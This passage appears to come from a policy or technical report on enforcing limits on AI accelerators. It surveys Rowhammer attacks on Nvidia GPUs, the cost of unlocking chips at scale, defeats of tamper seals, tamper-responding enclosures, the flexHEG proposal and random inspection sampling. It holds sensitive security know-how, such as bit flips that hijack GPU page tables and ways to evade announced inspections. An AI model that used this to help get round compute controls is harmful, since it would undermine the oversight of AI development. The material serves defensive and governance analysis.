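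Researchers have recently attacked the memory of real Nvidia GPUs through software alone, using a method called Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges arranged in rows. Each time the chip opens a row to read it, the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. The memory periodically refreshes every row, but if a program opens a row often enough between refreshes, a bit next door can flip. The number of openings has an upper limit:

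$$N_{\max} = \frac{T_{\text{refresh}}}{t_{\text{row}}}$$

where $T_{\text{refresh}}$ is the time between refreshes and $t_{\text{row}}$ is the shortest time between two openings. On the GPU that researchers first attacked, this comes to about 500,000. Memory chips also watch for rows that a program opens unusually often and refresh their neighbours early. Attackers open many decoy rows as well, so that the chip loses track of the ones that matter.

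In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card, the RTX A6000, a workstation model that cloud companies also rent out. They got only eight flips, but a single flip in each of five image-recognition models cut accuracy by 56% to 80%. The flip changed the top bit of a weight's exponent from 0 to 1. In a 16-bit number with a five-bit exponent, a format many models use for weights, this multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, so 0.5 becomes 32,768.

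In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips to take control of a GPU's memory. That memory holds page tables, which determine the physical memory each program can reach. The researchers used a bit flip to redirect one entry in their program's page table to another page table. The program could then edit its own permissions and read or write anything in the GPU's memory. From there, the researchers gained full control of the host computer.

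Both attacks worked only if the owner had switched off error correction, which Nvidia had recommended switching on. The A6000's error correction stores eight check bits for every 16 bytes. It can repair one wrong bit and detect two, but three wrong bits can look like a single error somewhere else, which the GPU then wrongly "repairs". *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from the same University of Toronto group, concentrated the hammering on the rows that mattered and produced up to 23,500 times as many flips as GPUHammer, enough to get two or three in the same 16 bytes.

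| Attack | GPUs with bit flips | Error correction | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | AI models lost most of their accuracy |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | Control of the GPU's memory and the host computer |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | Off on all four; also tested on the A6000 with it on | Control of the host computer with error correction on |

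The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gains control of the host on all four cards with error correction on. But the researchers showed this only on the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that gave no option to enable error correction. Nvidia issued a security notice in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a security advisory for a scientific computing network, the attack has no entry in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities.

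All four affected cards use GDDR6 memory, whereas the H100 and B200 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whose chips are stacked inside the package. GPUThor produced no bit flips on the A30, the only HBM model the researchers tried, or on several other cards, including the A10, L4 and L40. The researchers did not test an H100 or B200. The A30 result is weak evidence that HBM is safe, because they developed their method on GDDR6. GPUHammer cites earlier laboratory tests in which bits flipped in an older type of HBM after a row was opened about 20,000 times. GPUBreach adds that Nvidia's July 2025 notice lists the H100 and B200 generations among those that may be affected.

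The owner of an AI chip already controls the host computer, so they would gain nothing by taking it over. They would want to change memory that their own software cannot reach, such as the region that holds the managing firmware. Rowhammer could in principle do this, because the attacker only has to open rows next to the target. None of the three papers shows such an attack, and GPUBreach reports that the effect of its attack in confidential mode is unknown.

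Rowhammer can leave a lasting record on the GPU. When the GPU detects an error it can't correct, it permanently retires the affected row and uses a spare. On the A6000, nine such errors in one bank of memory exhausted the spares within 18 hours and set a flag that marks the card as defective. A dishonest customer could use this to claim a free replacement. But the GPU does not retire a row after a three-bit error that it wrongly repairs, and its counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. A careful attacker could also locate the weak bits one at a time, without causing the errors that lead to retirement.

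### Why a lack of published breaks proves little

Gu and colleagues list earlier attacks on Nvidia GPUs that exploit electromagnetic leaks, cache timing, code injection and flaws in the feature that divides one GPU among several users. None of these attacks physically breaks the fused keys or the boot ROM. The list is short and was not meant to be complete, but even a thorough search that found no such attack would be weak evidence of security.

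One reason is the cost of the chips ruined while practicing an attack. Someone who ruins 100 microcontrollers at $1 each while looking for the right laser settings loses $100. If an accelerator costs $30,000, a round figure assumed for illustration, ruining 100 of them costs $3 million.

Few hobbyists own an AI accelerator. Academic researchers often rent them, as the Toronto group did with three of its four cards, and renters can't solder wires to a GPU in someone else's data centre.

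Hackers have also had less motive to attack AI accelerators than games consoles. Breaking a console let them run software that its maker had forbidden. An H100 has no comparable restriction today, so its owner would gain little by breaking its start-up code. A licence limit would create that motive. Intelligence agencies and companies under export controls already have the most reason to look for a break, but they would also have the most reason to keep it secret.

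A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a chip has already been broken. If a break would become public with probability $r$, then finding no report lowers that chance to

$$\frac{0.5(1-r)}{0.5(1-r) + 0.5} = \frac{1-r}{2-r}$$

The chance falls to 9% for a popular console, where $r$ might be 0.9, but only to 44% for an AI accelerator, where $r$ might be 0.2. The inputs are guesses, but the same silence is much stronger evidence in the console's case.

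### What it would cost to unlock 10,000 chips

An attacker pays a fixed cost $F$ to develop a method and a further cost $v$ to apply it to each chip. For $N$ chips, the cost per chip is

$$c = \frac{F}{N} + v$$

Suppose the research costs $5 million and each chip then needs $500 of parts and labour, perhaps for a small glitching implant. Across 10,000 chips, the number in Petrie's scenario, the research adds $500 per chip, for a total of $1,000, or about 3% of the assumed $30,000 price. For 100 chips, the total would be $50,500 each, and the attacker would do better to spend the money on other chips.

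The result changes if each chip needs laboratory work or may not survive it. If a fraction $q$ of the chips is destroyed and each costs $P$ to replace, the cost per working chip becomes

$$c = \frac{F}{N} + \frac{v + qP}{1-q}$$

where $N$ now counts only the chips that work afterwards. The table uses $5,000 for laboratory work, which is about what Keysight gives as the price of renting an ion-beam machine with an operator for ten hours.

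| Work on each chip | Chips destroyed | Added cost per working chip | Share of a $30,000 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | None | $1,000 | 3% |
| $500 | 20% | $8,625 | 29% |
| $5,000 | None | $5,500 | 18% |
| $5,000 | 20% | $14,250 | 48% |
| $5,000 | 50% | $40,500 | 135% |

Destroying chips raises the cost per chip more than making the research harder does. If the research cost ten times as much, $50 million, the first row would rise by $4,500 per chip, whereas losing a fifth of the chips adds $7,625. A designer who expects large-scale attacks should therefore care less about the first break than about the work and risk each further chip involves.

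The chip's price is only a rough measure. An owner who can't legally buy an unrestricted accelerator may value one at well above $30,000, while a chip that has dropped to 1% of its speed is worth very little in that state. Even the costs in the last row would not stop the billion-dollar project that Petrie treats as the main adversary. It would need to spend $600 million on 20,000 chips and $105 million on research and laboratory work, leaving almost $300 million. Obtaining the extra 10,000 chips without attracting attention might be harder than paying for them.

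These figures also assume that one treatment permanently unlocks a chip. The attack would cost far more if the attacker had to repeat a laser fault after every power cut. Exploiting a published flaw in the boot ROM would cost far less, because $v$ would be close to zero and later attackers would not have to pay for the research.

### Companies, criminal groups and states

Ansari divides attackers into three tiers: commercial actors, well-resourced non-state actors and states. Companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting would mostly use software, for example by altering weakly protected firmware or exploiting mistakes in the licence check. Ansari thinks signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can in principle stop them. That may underestimate companies, since the equipment for the AMD glitch cost about $42 and a large company could easily afford the physical attack in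 the first row of the table. Fear of prosecution, or of losing Nvidia's support, would probably deter such a company more than the expense.

Ansari thinks well-resourced groups in countries that tolerate them could use physical attacks selectively, for example by glitching the circuit that checks a licence or working out a key from the power a chip uses. Ansari doubts that Petrie's security blocks, at about 40,000 transistors each, leave enough room for defences against such attacks. This objection matters more for design effort than for chip area, because even if the defences tripled the size of every block, 10,000 blocks would take up only about 1.5% of an H100's transistors.

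States have laboratories that can cut and rejoin a chip's wiring with an ion beam, or probe it directly. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to do this to thousands of chips, and worries more about a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run. The table supports Ansari's point about scale only if each chip has to be attacked in the laboratory. A state could instead use its laboratory on a few chips to find a flaw in their start-up code and then unlock the rest through software, much as researchers used a voltage glitch to find the Tegra X1's USB flaw.

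*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge. Ansari does not think the protection has to be perfect. Breaking the limit should cost companies and non-state groups more than obeying it. An attack by a state should leave evidence that somebody can find later, a standard Ansari borrows from nuclear inspections.

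## Seals, sensors and enclosures meant to reveal tampering

Engineers can make a chip record tampering, as a broken seal does, or respond to it by erasing its secrets or disabling itself. A device that only records tampering keeps working after an attack, so the record helps only if an inspector visits, recognises it and can impose a penalty. A device that responds doesn't need an inspector, but it has to detect the attack before the attacker finishes, and a false alarm can destroy a working chip.

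Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that recording tampering is enough for checking what an owner has already done, as long as the owner fears getting caught. Limiting future use requires a response to tampering, because an owner who stops caring about getting caught could otherwise open the chips and keep using them. Erasing secrets protects an attestation key but would do little for a chip that only enforces a limit. Petrie's security blocks hold only a public key, so there is no secret to erase, and the response has to stop the chip from computing.

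### How quickly people defeat seals

A seal shows that somebody has entered an enclosure but, unlike a lock, doesn't resist entry. Common types include adhesive labels, crimped metal cables and loops of optical fibre, usually with a serial number so that an attacker can't simply fit a duplicate. On an AI server, a seal across the lid could reveal that someone had opened the case to solder on a glitching device or insert a memory interposer.

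Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years trying to defeat seals, which means opening a seal and then closing or replacing it without the inspector noticing. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that the team defeated all 244 types it studied closely, using tools available to almost anyone. The table covers the fastest attack on each type.

| Measure | Mean | Median |
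|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same type | $0.62 | $0.09 |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The attack times are for one well-practised person, and learning to do an attack well often took much longer than devising it. Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones, with each extra dollar adding an average of 0.3 seconds to the attack time. About a fifth of the seal types had a role in nuclear safeguards (Johnston and Warner, *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, 2010). In an earlier study of 94 types, Johnston and Garcia reported defeat times from 3 seconds to 125 minutes (*Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*).

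The evidence that inspectors would have missed these attacks is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Of the team's 393 attacks, only 7% passed blind or double-blind tests with the seal's real users, and another 7% passed informal tests. For 52%, the users agreed after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work. For the rest, the team relied on its own judgement.

An attack also counted as a defeat if it fooled the normal inspection procedure, even if a more careful inspection would have exposed it. In *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston and Garcia put only about 15% of 289 defeats in the worst category, for attacks they knew of no way to detect, even with laboratory forensics.

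Better inspection could therefore help a lot, but it is unclear how much training would improve it. Johnston's team recommends that inspectors learn the likely attacks, study samples of attacked seals and practise, but its summaries give no figure for the improvement. In a test at a 2006 symposium, a student on the team tampered with consumer packaging by simple methods, and 71 tamper-detection experts did no better than guessing. This is only weak evidence about inspectors who have trained on one type of seal and have an earlier photograph of the seal they are checking.

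For adhesive labels, such photographs are close to essential. Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team (2006) recommends a blink comparator, which switches rapidly between the old and new images so any difference appears to flicker. The team considers these labels useful mainly for bluffing unless inspectors make some comparison of this kind.

### Johnston's objections and nuclear safeguards

Johnston objects to the basic design of ordinary seals because they have to preserve evidence of an intrusion until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to repair the seal or fit a counterfeit. A seal can instead store secret information showing that it hasn't been opened, and erase that information when someone opens it. To hide the intrusion, the intruder would then have to recreate the erased information.

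Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006), in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, describe a prototype called the Time Trap, built from $8 of parts. It sits inside a container and holds a secret key $K$. Every minute it computes a short code from the key and the time $t$:

$$\text{code}_t = H(K, t)$$

When light enters the container, the seal erases the key within microseconds and permanently displays the time and that minute's code. An intruder can read this code but can't compute the one the seal should show when the inspector later opens the container. The prototype's codes have only two letters, each from a set of 13, so a guess has a 1 in 169 chance of being right, but a real device could use longer codes. Similarly, if an AI chip erased its attestation key on intrusion, its failure to sign would be the evidence of tampering.

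A dead battery also erases the key, and Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that no electronic seal can reliably distinguish battery failure from tampering. Johnston and Warner also list false alarms as an unsolved problem and complain that "nobody is interested in better seals".

Johnston has applied these criticisms to nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries divert nuclear material to weapons. Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007) argue in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* that seals and standard encryption do not adequately protect monitoring equipment from physical and electronic attack. An insider might also defeat even a well-designed seal, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does no meaningful background checks on its inspectors, according to Physics Today's *Challenges in national nuclear security need specific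 viable solutions*.

Nuclear safeguards practice addresses some of this. For decades, the IAEA's standard metal seal had unique marks on the inside, which the agency photographed before use and checked against the photographs after an inspector removed the seal. According to Ansari, the agency also combines seals with accounts of declared material, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. A country that opened a container would have to keep all of this evidence consistent. Johnston and Garcia accept that seals are usually one layer among several, though they consider the combination extraordinarily difficult to analyse.

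The layered approach makes a single defeated seal less serious, but it works because the country reports what it has and lets inspectors check. Inspectors would have much less to compare with a seal if AI chips reported nothing.

Johnston also found simple, cheap countermeasures for 60% of the attacks, often a change in how people fit or inspect the seal. However, Johnston and Garcia describe security managers who relax when they hear that a countermeasure exists and then never introduce it.

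### Coatings, meshes and sensors

The simplest protection inside the case is a hard, opaque resin over the circuit board. It hides the wiring and is difficult to remove without breaking the parts underneath. It also shows cuts and scratches, but as with a seal, someone has to inspect it to find them.

A conductive mesh can detect an attack as it happens. Fine conducting lines zigzag over the whole surface of an enclosure while a circuit inside measures their resistance or capacitance. Cutting a line or pressing two together changes the reading. How small a hole the mesh can detect depends on its spacing. If the lines have width $w$ and the gaps between them have width $g$, a round hole must completely cut at least one line, wherever the attacker drills, if its diameter $d$ satisfies

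$$d \ge 2w + g$$

If a mesh's lines and gaps are both 0.1 millimetres wide, any hole of 0.3 millimetres or more cuts through a line. A smaller hole might only narrow a line or pass between two, so designers stack layers with their lines offset. An attacker may also try to connect a wire around a line before cutting it, which is harder when the mesh is buried in resin.

Other sensors detect attacks that leave the mesh intact. A light sensor detects an open lid. A temperature sensor detects freezing, which an attacker could use to make memory keep its contents for longer, then cut the module's power before it erased its keys. Voltage sensors, like the glitch detectors discussed earlier, detect disturbances in the power supply. Another method fills the enclosure with radio waves and measures how they reflect, since a probe or a hole changes the pattern. Petrie and Aarne note that researchers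 have tested their prototype of this method only against metal probes.

All of these sensors need power at all times, including in transit and storage. If the device has no battery, an attacker could unplug it and open it without triggering them.

### Enclosures that supply a key

An enclosure can protect a device without a battery if its own physical properties provide the key. No two meshes are exactly alike, and the differences in capacitance between their lines can serve as a string of bits, $r$. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function, or PUF. The device measures the enclosure each time it starts, and drilling through the enclosure changes the bits.

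Temperature and age also change the readings slightly, so the device has to tolerate small errors. At the factory, it chooses a random codeword $c$ from an error-correcting code and stores $h = r \oplus c$, where $\oplus$ flips bits as in the memory-encryption formula. Later it takes a new reading $r'$ and computes

$$r' \oplus h = c \oplus (r \oplus r')$$

If $r'$ differs from $r$ in only a few places, error correction recovers $c$, from which the device derives its key.

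Suppose the only codewords are 000 and 111. If the original reading is $r = 101$ and the chosen codeword is $c = 111$, the device stores their XOR, $h = 010$. A slightly different reading of 100, XORed with $h$, gives 110, which a majority vote corrects to 111. If drilling changes the reading to 011, the result is 001, which the vote changes to 000, and the device derives the wrong key. A real enclosure would use many more bits, but its designers would still have to choose how many errors to correct. Correcting more of them prevents false alarms but lets more damage go unnoticed.

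This can disable a stolen or altered accelerator only if the key decrypts something the accelerator can't run without, and Petrie and Aarne suggest its firmware or calibration values. But a capable attacker would need only one decrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from a dishonest employee of the manufacturer, to get every chip that uses it running again. The measurements can also take seconds, which is too long to stop a fast attack on a running device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* therefore proposes that the same circuit switch to continuous monitoring once it has derived the key.

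### Fuses that record an intrusion

A fuse can keep a permanent record of tampering. Samsung has used one in its phones since 2013 to record that unapproved start-up software has run. In an AI chip, a sensor circuit could blow such a fuse on detecting an intrusion, and the chip could keep working until an inspector read the fuse.

The record would survive a loss of power, but writing it takes power, so an attacker who disabled the sensor or cut its supply quickly enough would leave the fuse blank. The inspector also needs a trustworthy way to read the fuse. If the chip's firmware reports the value, an attacker who controls the firmware can report a blank fuse. A chip could include the value in a signed attestation instead, but the inspector could then trust the record only if the attestation key had stayed secret.

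### FIPS 140-3 and IBM's coprocessors

The best-known standard for such protections is FIPS 140-3, which the US government uses to certify modules that store and use cryptographic keys. It has four levels. Level 3 requires a hard coating or a strong enclosure that shows signs of entry, and any ventilation holes must be shaped to prevent undetected probing. If the module has a door or removable cover, opening it must erase any unprotected keys. The manufacturer must also either make the module react to abnormal voltage and temperature or have a laboratory confirm that these don't compromise it.

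Level 4 requires the module to shut down or erase its keys when the voltage or temperature leaves its normal range. It also requires protection against fault injection. A module with several chips needs an envelope that detects cutting, drilling, grinding or dissolving and then erases the keys.

The standard is only a partial model for AI chips. It is meant to protect keys, and a module can meet it by erasing them, even if the module does not permanently lose its ability to compute. Certification also does not include an estimate of what a successful attack would cost.

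IBM has built coprocessors to level 4, the highest level of this standard and its predecessors, since the IBM 4758 of the late 1990s. Banks use them to protect payment keys. Each coprocessor is a card that plugs into a server and has a mesh and resin around its processor and memory. Battery-powered sensors watch for drilling, X-rays, and abnormal temperature or voltage. Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale in 2025, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices, but the makers publish little about the defences, and it is unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state.

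Researchers broke the 4758 without opening, heating or drilling into it, so its sensors had nothing to detect. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at the University of Cambridge found that they could make its banking software reveal keys by combining commands that it normally allowed. They needed about 20 minutes of access, one employee's permission to load parts of keys, a circuit board costing about $1,000 and roughly two days of computing. IBM then changed the software.

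An enclosure can also fail to cover something important. In 2008 another Cambridge team, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson, used a bent paperclip to record card details and PINs from a payment terminal by tapping a data line that its mesh and tamper switches didn't cover. Payment terminals have to meet less demanding standards than IBM's cards, so the attack is better evidence about the risk of incomplete coverage than about the strength of level 4 devices.

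### The flexHEG proposal

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), which would put an AI accelerator and a guarantee processor together in an enclosure of this type. The processor would sit between the accelerator and everything else and check the accelerator's work against a set of rules. Any change to the rules could require signatures from several parties, such as governments. The processor could also block the accelerator if its owner didn't install an update every three months, for example.

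If the sensors detected an intrusion, the device would erase its secrets, including the key that signs its statements. It could also permanently disable the accelerator, and Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to do this. Charged capacitors could send a destructive voltage through the chip, which would work on existing designs. Thousands or millions of antifuses spread through the circuit could make it unusable, but the chip's designer would have to include them from the start. The most drastic option is nanothermite, a thin layer of reactive particles that burns through the chip when a small current ignites it. The tamper circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

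*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes similar enclosures and several additions. Separate protections could check and trigger one another, so that an attacker couldn't study and defeat them one at a time. Parts of an accelerator could be designed to work only with known parts. Manufacturers could also vary the design between chips, so that an attack developed on one would work on only a fraction of the rest. Most research on tamper protection concerns smartcards and other low-power chips, and its proponents acknowledge that adapting it to AI hardware may take substantial work.

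Petrie and colleagues write that reaching a very high standard of physical security "could take several years". For a version that only reveals tampering, using existing seals, locks and cameras, Petrie and Aarne estimate one to three years and between 2 and 10 person-years of work. For protections built into the accelerator itself, they estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work until the new chips displace the old ones in frontier AI development. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the earlier memo on the idea, expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, but in April 2026 Ansari still rated the design as needing research and development.

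Petrie and Aarne also do not expect the result to stop every attacker. They think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and they find the cost per device of doing so hard to estimate. That figure matters more than the cost of the first break, as the comparison for 10,000 chips showed.

David Dalrymple originally proposed a chip that would enforce its rules silently, applying them automatically and sending nothing to any authority. The authority would not even need to know who owned the chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that this was probably infeasible for early versions. It would require nearly flawless tamper protection, and nobody could justify that much trust in a technology before it had been widely used. They expect occasional physical inspections to be needed, which requires a register of who owns the chips and where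 they are.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

IBM's cards draw a few tens of watts, while Nvidia's B200 can give off 1,200. Anything placed between the chip and its cooling plate makes it hotter. A layer of thickness $L$, area $A$ and thermal conductivity $k$ raises the temperature by

$$\Delta T = \frac{PL}{kA}$$

where $P$ is the power passing through it. Take a plastic film 0.1 millimetres thick, with a conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, over the B200's roughly 1,600 square millimetres of silicon. At 1,200 watts it would add 375°C, which would destroy the chip. A silicon layer of the same thickness conducts heat about 750 times better and would add only half a degree. This is one attraction of bonding a protective silicon layer to the back of a chip, as AMD plans to do.

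The alternative is to put the cooling plate inside the enclosure and carry the heat out through the wall. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a probe. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no pipe would have to cross the wall.

Repairs favour small enclosures. Suppose each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing in a year, a figure assumed for illustration. If one enclosure holds 72 of them, as many as Nvidia's NVL72 rack, the chance that at least one fails is

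$$1 - 0.95^{72} \approx 98\%$$

If a chip broke inside a sealed enclosure, the operator would have to either leave it there or open the enclosure, which gives an attacker an excuse to open it too. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the remaining chips can keep working after a failure. This is easier in a system like the NVL72, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grid of chips, where one failure disrupts the routes between others.

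False alarms are a bigger problem for a device that destroys itself when it detects tampering. If each of 100,000 accelerators averaged one false alarm per thousand years, the owner would lose about 100 chips a year. At the $30,000 price assumed earlier, that is $3 million a year, or 0.1% of what the chips cost. The interruptions could matter more than the money, because a training run using all of the chips would lose one every three or four days.

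The average also leaves out events that affect many chips at once. A cooling failure could overheat a whole hall and set off thousands of temperature sensors together. IBM's manuals warn that temperatures outside the permitted range can permanently disable a coprocessor, even during shipping. The flexHEG memo suggests a fail-safe that ignites the nanothermite when power is lost, so that an attacker can't disable it by cutting the power. A flat battery would then destroy the chip too.

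Designers could make the sensors less sensitive, but an owner might exploit their willingness to do so. Johnston and Garcia describe burglars who shake a bank's windows every night until the police stop responding to the alarm. The owner of a large data centre could likewise cause a few harmless-looking alarms, complain about the losses and press for less sensitive settings before a real attack.

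A milder response would reduce the losses. The chip could erase a key it needs to start, and the manufacturer could restore the key after examining the chip. But someone would have to decide whether each alarm was genuine, and an owner who wanted to unlock thousands of chips could try to bribe the people who restore the keys.

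## Detecting altered chips that send no reports

No AI accelerator on sale is publicly known to disable itself when tampered with. If chips enforce a limit but send no reports, an authority therefore has to send people to inspect the chips to learn whether the limit still works. What the inspectors find will depend on how the owner altered the chips.

### What each attack leaves for an inspector

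| Attack | Mark on the silicon | Mark on the board | Trace after power-off | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitching | None | Wires, missing capacitors or an implant, unless the owner repairs the board | The marks on the board | Someone who opens the case |
| Laser fault | Opened package, often thinner silicon | Signs that somebody removed or refitted the chip | The damage, but not the flipped bit | Someone who takes off the cooler and looks at the chip |
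| Reading fuses under a microscope | The chip is destroyed | An empty place or a replacement chip | A missing chip | Someone who checks every chip against a register |
| Boot ROM exploit | None | None, or a small device that reruns the exploit | The device or altered storage, if the owner used either | Someone who examines the memory before the power goes off |
| Side channels and software undervolting | None | None | Altered start-up firmware in some cases | Someone who compares the firmware with the official copy |
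| Memory interposer | None | A board between the processor and its memory module | The board, until somebody removes it | Someone who opens the server in time |

Laser damage and missing chips are the easiest to find. Glitching devices and interposers are easy to find only while they are installed, and boot ROM exploits and side-channel attacks may leave nothing to find.

Side-channel attacks and interposers work on the server's main processor, so they matter mainly for a limit that relies on that processor's attestation. To defeat a limit inside the accelerator, an owner would more likely use a glitch or a flaw in the start-up code. Either could unlock the chip until the next power-off. The owner could glitch a chip, remove the glitching equipment and train a model for weeks, and an inspector who visited during that time might find only a few solder marks.

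In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes random inspections of AI chips and is more optimistic about physical evidence. Shavit assumes that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide. This is true of laser attacks and fuse imaging, but not of voltage glitching or boot ROM exploits, which are also the cheapest to repeat on thousands of chips.

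### How many chips to check

Inspectors can't open every server in a large data centre, but they can choose chips at random. Suppose the owner has altered a share $f$ of the chips, and a test catches an altered chip with probability $q$. One random check finds an altered chip with probability $fq$, so $n$ checks find at least one with probability of about

$$P = 1 - (1 - fq)^n$$

To reach a chosen probability $P$, the inspectors need

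$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-fq)}$$

The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip when 1% of the chips are altered. The last column assumes that the test also wrongly flags 1% of unaltered chips.

| Chance that the test catches an altered chip ($q$) | Checks needed | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 3 |
| 50% | 598 | 6 |
| 10% | 2,995 | 30 |
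| 1% | 29,956 | about 300 |
| 0% | No number is enough | – |

For a given share of altered chips, the size of the fleet hardly affects how many checks are needed to find one. In Petrie's main scenario, an adversary unlocks 10,000 chips. If those were 1% of a fleet of a million, 299 perfect checks would probably find one. Finding one of 100 altered chips in a fleet of 10,000 would take about the same number. If the owner had altered the whole fleet, a single perfect check would be enough.

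The quality of the test matters much more, and inspectors may not know how good their test is. Suppose a test always catches laser damage and never catches a boot ROM exploit, and the inspectors think the owner is equally likely to have used either. The overall chance of detection can't exceed 50%, however many chips they examine, because every check will miss the exploit if the owner used it. Setting $q$ at 50% and making 598 checks would therefore be a mistake. An owner who knows how the test works will choose the method it misses.

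False alarms make a positive result hard to interpret. With a 1% error rate, an owner who had altered nothing would still set off at least one alarm in 300 checks with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

A single alarm is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Even if 1% of the chips are altered and the test catches all of them, only about half the alarms will be genuine. A second test with the same error rate would cut the expected false alarms from three to 0.03 if its errors were independent of the first test's, but both tests may go wrong for the same reason, such as solder marks left by a legitimate repair.

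An owner who had destroyed a chip to read its fuses could say that it failed in normal use, since such failures are fairly common in large fleets. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 data-centre GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 would have about 45 replacements a year. To check the owner's account, inspectors would need repair records, and preferably the failed chips themselves.

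Some checks destroy the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors may need to confirm that a few randomly selected new chips match the agreed design. To do this, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes stripping a chip layer by layer and scanning each layer with an electron microscope. This could reveal a backdoor added during manufacture, and if every chip had the backdoor, one good scan might be enough. It would not reveal whether a chip's owner had glitched it. At the $30,000 price assumed earlier, 299 such checks would destroy about $9 million worth of chips. Ansari cites an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues whose top level, which they consider not yet feasible, combines destructive testing with short-notice visits.

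### The owner's time to prepare

The formula holds only if the chips are in the same state during the visit as before it, but an owner with enough warning can remove a device or restart a chip without the exploit. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, the DDRop interposer takes minutes to install, and removing it probably takes no longer. If each device took ten minutes to remove, ten technicians could clear 100 servers in under two hours. Clearing 10,000 would take them about a week of nonstop work, so a surprise visit has a better chance of exposing a large violation than a small one.

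This advantage disappears if the inspectors announce which chips they want to see. If 1% of the fleet is altered, a list of 299 chips will include about three altered ones, and the owner has to restore only those three.

Avellar and Grunewald's proposal for random return requests would have this weakness if inspectors used it to look for altered chips. The US export-control agency would choose chips by serial number, and the owner would have to send them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office within perhaps 24 to 48 hours. The deadline is meant to show that the chips were already in the country, and it should work well for that, but two days is plenty of time to remove a glitching device or restore the original firmware. To catch such alterations, inspectors would have to choose the chips after arriving at the owner's site and examine them there.

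They would also have to check that the chips were real. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the indictment of three men accused of diverting AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas where the company was supposed to store the real servers. According to the indictment, they showed replicas to the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025 and later prepared some for a government inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that one of the three has since pleaded guilty, while a co-founder of the manufacturer, Super Micro, denies the charges.

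Reading stickers would be almost useless against such replicas. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works, and they consider a signed attestation from a powered-on chip stronger evidence of identity than a serial number. Attestation would be compatible with silent enforcement if the chip signed statements only when an inspector asked and sent nothing between visits. But the chip would need an attestation key, which an owner could try to steal.

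### Shavit's usage logs

Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors would examine each chip's physical condition and a record of what it had been doing. At random times, the chip's firmware would copy the part of the AI model in its memory to the owner's storage and keep a hash of the copy. An inspector would confirm the chip's serial number, read the hashes and check that nobody had tampered with the logging. The owner would then have to produce a training record that accounts for each hash. Shavit suggests checking these records on computers that both sides trust, so the owner wouldn't have to reveal the model or its data. Researchers don't yet know how to make false records reliably hard to produce.

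The sample size follows from the same formula as before. Here $f$ is the share of chips that took part in a forbidden training run, and $q$ is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot during the inspection period. If snapshots occur at an average rate of $\lambda$ per day over $T$ days, then

$$q = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

An average of one snapshot every ten days gives a 95% chance of at least one snapshot in 30 days. Shavit calculates that if an owner of 100,000 H100s used 4,030 of them for a year on a forbidden run of $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ operations, inspectors would need to sample about 60 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching the run.

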